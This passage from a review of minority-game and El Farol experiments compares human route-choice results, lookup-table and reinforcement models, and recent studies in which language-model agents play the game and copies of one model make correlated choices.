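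Chmura and colleagues suggest that players without headcounts changed roads partly to find out how the other road was doing. This makes sense in the route-choice experiment but not in the minority game, where a player who loses on one road already knows that the other road won. A better explanation may be that headcounts let players allow for the effect of their own choice, which they cannot do if they know only which side won.

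However, Bottazzi and Devetag's groups of five also saw how everyone had chosen, and this did not improve their results. Kets regards the effect of information as an unsolved puzzle. In one experiment on the market entry game, players who knew more about the others' choices could earn less on average. In another, players with such information eventually reached a pure-strategy equilibrium. One possible reason is that a player who always enters the market can persuade others to stay out. In the minority game, always choosing the same side does not guarantee any benefit.

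The groups' Yule coefficients show a pattern that Chmura and colleagues do not discuss. The table lists the 12 groups in order of how much the split varied.

| Without headcounts: standard deviation | Average Q | With headcounts: standard deviation | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 1.36 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
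| 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| 1.50 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 0.21 |

Groups with more direct responses had larger swings when players didn't know the headcounts and smaller swings when they did. Six groups of each kind are too few to be sure, but the rule of Reents and colleagues, in which winners stay and losers switch with a small probability, could produce both results. Every player who followed that rule would have a Q of 1, whatever the probability. The split stays close to even when losers rarely switch, but they overfill the other side when they switch often. Perhaps players who knew the headcounts switched less often after losing.

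The number of road changes in each group would test this, but the numbers that Chmura and colleagues print are probably a mistake. They are identical, group by group, to those that Selten and colleagues had already published for 18 players.

### Larger groups

Chmura and Pitz (2007), in *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*, repeated the route-choice game with up to 90 people, increasing road capacity in proportion. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation if everyone chose the side road independently with probability 1/3.

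| Players | Equilibrium number on the side road | Average number | Standard deviation | With independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 5.98 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 12 | 12.21 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 54 | 18 | 17.98 | 3.24 | 3.46 |
| 72 | 24 | 24.2 | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 30.02 | 5.02 | 4.47 |

The average was close to equilibrium for every group size, but the two largest groups varied more than independent players would. The lookup-table model predicts something similar, since adding players without lengthening their memory leads to crowding. But there was only one session for each of the four larger sizes, and the extra variation was 12% to 14%, so it could be due to chance.

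### A simulation with four lookup tables

Chmura and Pitz compared their players with a simple learning model. Each simulated player can take road A, take road B, respond directly or respond in the contrarian way. Each of these four options has a weight, and the player picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If the chosen option wins a point, its weight goes up by one.

These options are the minority game's four lookup tables for a memory of one round. A direct responder stays after winning and changes after losing, so always takes the road that won last time. This is the "copy" table, and the contrarian response is the "opposite" table. The simulation is a minority game with M = 1 in which every player holds every table.

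Under Challet and Zhang's rules, nine such players would all choose the same side every second time a given history came up, and the fluctuation would be five times the coin-toss benchmark. The simulated players did about as well as coin-tossers, with a standard deviation between 1.45 and 1.50. They avoid crowding onto one side because they choose at random among their options and give points only to the option they used.

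Chmura and Pitz thought the model fitted the experiments surprisingly well. They tested whether its results fell between the lowest and highest values from the 12 groups. For the standard deviation, that range was 0.67 to 1.50, and the model's result is at the very top of it. The model describes people without headcounts fairly well, but it cannot explain why people with headcounts did so much better, because it does not use them.

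### Writing strategies in advance

Working out a player's rule from their choices alone is hard, so Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, asked people to submit complete strategies instead. Between rounds, participants could test new strategies against those from the previous round and revise their own.

The strategies differed widely, yet the overall results resembled the coin-toss equilibrium, so the group gained little from testing and revising them. Linde and colleagues then made the strategies compete in an evolutionary simulation, and the survivors coordinated much better.

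This is the opposite of what Challet and Zhang found when they replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best, which made the swings very large. Copies of a lookup table always choose alike after the same history, but copies of a strategy can choose differently if it also uses something the players don't share, such as their own past choices or a coin toss.

### How well the lookup-table model describes people

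Kets argues that the lookup-table model fits the experiments better than most standard learning models. The standard models usually predict that players will settle into a pure-strategy equilibrium, but in most experiments the split kept changing while its average stayed close to equilibrium. The lookup-table model predicts both the changing split and the average. Coin tossing and Chmura and Pitz's simulation do too, so this evidence does not favor lookup tables over them.

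Kets also points to the direct and contrarian responders, whose opposite reactions partly cancel out like the model's crowds and anticrowds. This has some support, but direct responders outnumbered contrarian ones three to one in Selten's experiment, so the two groups could not have cancelled each other out if everyone had reacted to every result. The students' reluctance to change roads probably did as much to keep the swings small.

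The lookup-table model most clearly lacks that reluctance and people's attention to their own past results. In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2014) observed teams of players and found that the more successful ones came to pay more attention to their own past successes than to what other teams did, which they took as support for reinforcement learning.

These experiments do not test the model's most distinctive predictions, which are that the fluctuation depends on α, that the history stops being informative in the crowded phase, and that a false record works about as well as a true one if everybody sees it. An experimenter could easily show people a false record, but testing the role of α is harder because it requires large groups and control over how much people remember.

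### Language models in the bar

In newer experiments, researchers describe the game to a language model in a prompt and treat its reply as a player's choice. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled all of them, but each had its own position and notes and could exchange messages with agents nearby. The bar counted as crowded when it held 12 or more agents.

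In ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar stayed in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues compare this to people who accept a result that is good enough. But the prompt gave the agents no goal or payoff, so they lost nothing by staying in a crowded bar. The agents' behavior also depended on what the model had learned about bars. When the researchers changed the bar to a library, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in.

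*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) had three or four agents choose whether to go to a bar, with a point gained for a right choice and a point lost for a wrong one. Staying away was right when too many went. With four agents and two places, agents running larger models such as GPT-4 overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and agents running smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had gone with probability 1/2, this would have happened in 31.25% of rounds.

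The comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because players who want points would not all choose with probability 1/2. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each goes about 65% of the time and the bar is too full in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. Mori and Johnson also warn that their 43 runs differed in several ways besides model size, including the personalities that the prompts assigned.

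In groups of three language-model agents with the same personality, the bar seems to have overfilled because most agents went too often. The researchers suggest instead that the models reason alike and so move together, but in their data the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. Three independent players who each went 80% of the time would overfill a bar with one place in about 90% of rounds, and agents with an "optimist" prompt did so in 89%.

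### Copies of the same model

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) gives better evidence that copies of a model can move together. The researchers ran a minority game with 11 agents, some using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The prompt gave each agent the last three winning sides, its own recent choices and its score. Agents gained a point for each win and lost a point for each loss.

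| Agents using the stronger model | Their share of the group | Their advantage in points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 |

The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, estimated by interpolation. Even the single stronger agent lost an average of 0.13 points per round, while the others lost 0.25, about the same as each player would lose in a group of eleven coin-tossers.

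Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. After a given history, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it about 54% of the time, while a stronger agent chooses the other side about 74% of the time. A few stronger agents can benefit from this, but each leans much more heavily, so it doesn't take many to make their side the larger one. The two leans cancel out when the stronger agents' share is about 0.14, close to the measured value. Beyond that point, stronger agents could keep an advantage by dividing themselves between the sides. With six of them, the best division would have given them an advantage of 0.36, but they were 0.33 behind, close to the 0.30 that the model predicts for agents that all follow the same rule.

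The stronger agents therefore behaved somewhat like players holding the same lookup table. They read the same history and tended to respond to it in the same way, and no opposing crowd cancelled out their choices. The resemblance is only partial because each agent also saw its own record and the model's replies were partly random. The correlation between two stronger agents' choices was about 0.24 in the mixed groups, whereas it would be 1 for players using identical tables.

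Even a weak tendency to agree can produce large fluctuations in a large group. When all 11 agents used the stronger model, the average correlation was 0.16 and the fluctuation was 2.6 times the coin-toss benchmark. With the same correlation, 101 agents would have a fluctuation 17 times the benchmark.

Running the same model is not enough to cause this. The Flash-Lite agents' choices were uncorrelated, and a group of only these agents did as well as coin-tossers. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number, which could have helped the copies choose differently. The correlation fell at two of the three shares where they could measure it, but the stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and few choices seemed to follow the number.

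The study is a pilot with one pair of models, one prompt and at most three runs per setting, and Chong and colleagues treat several of their hypotheses as open. The stronger agents may not have been responding to the weaker ones at all. The six stronger agents were a majority of the 11, so any rule they shared would have made them lose. There is only weak evidence that they were responding. They went against the weaker agents' lean in 54% of their choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. The single stronger agent's advantage also suggests a response, but it is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. It is also unclear whether the six lost because they shared a model or because that model was stronger. To find out, Chong and colleagues suggest replacing them with six copies of a model of middling ability.
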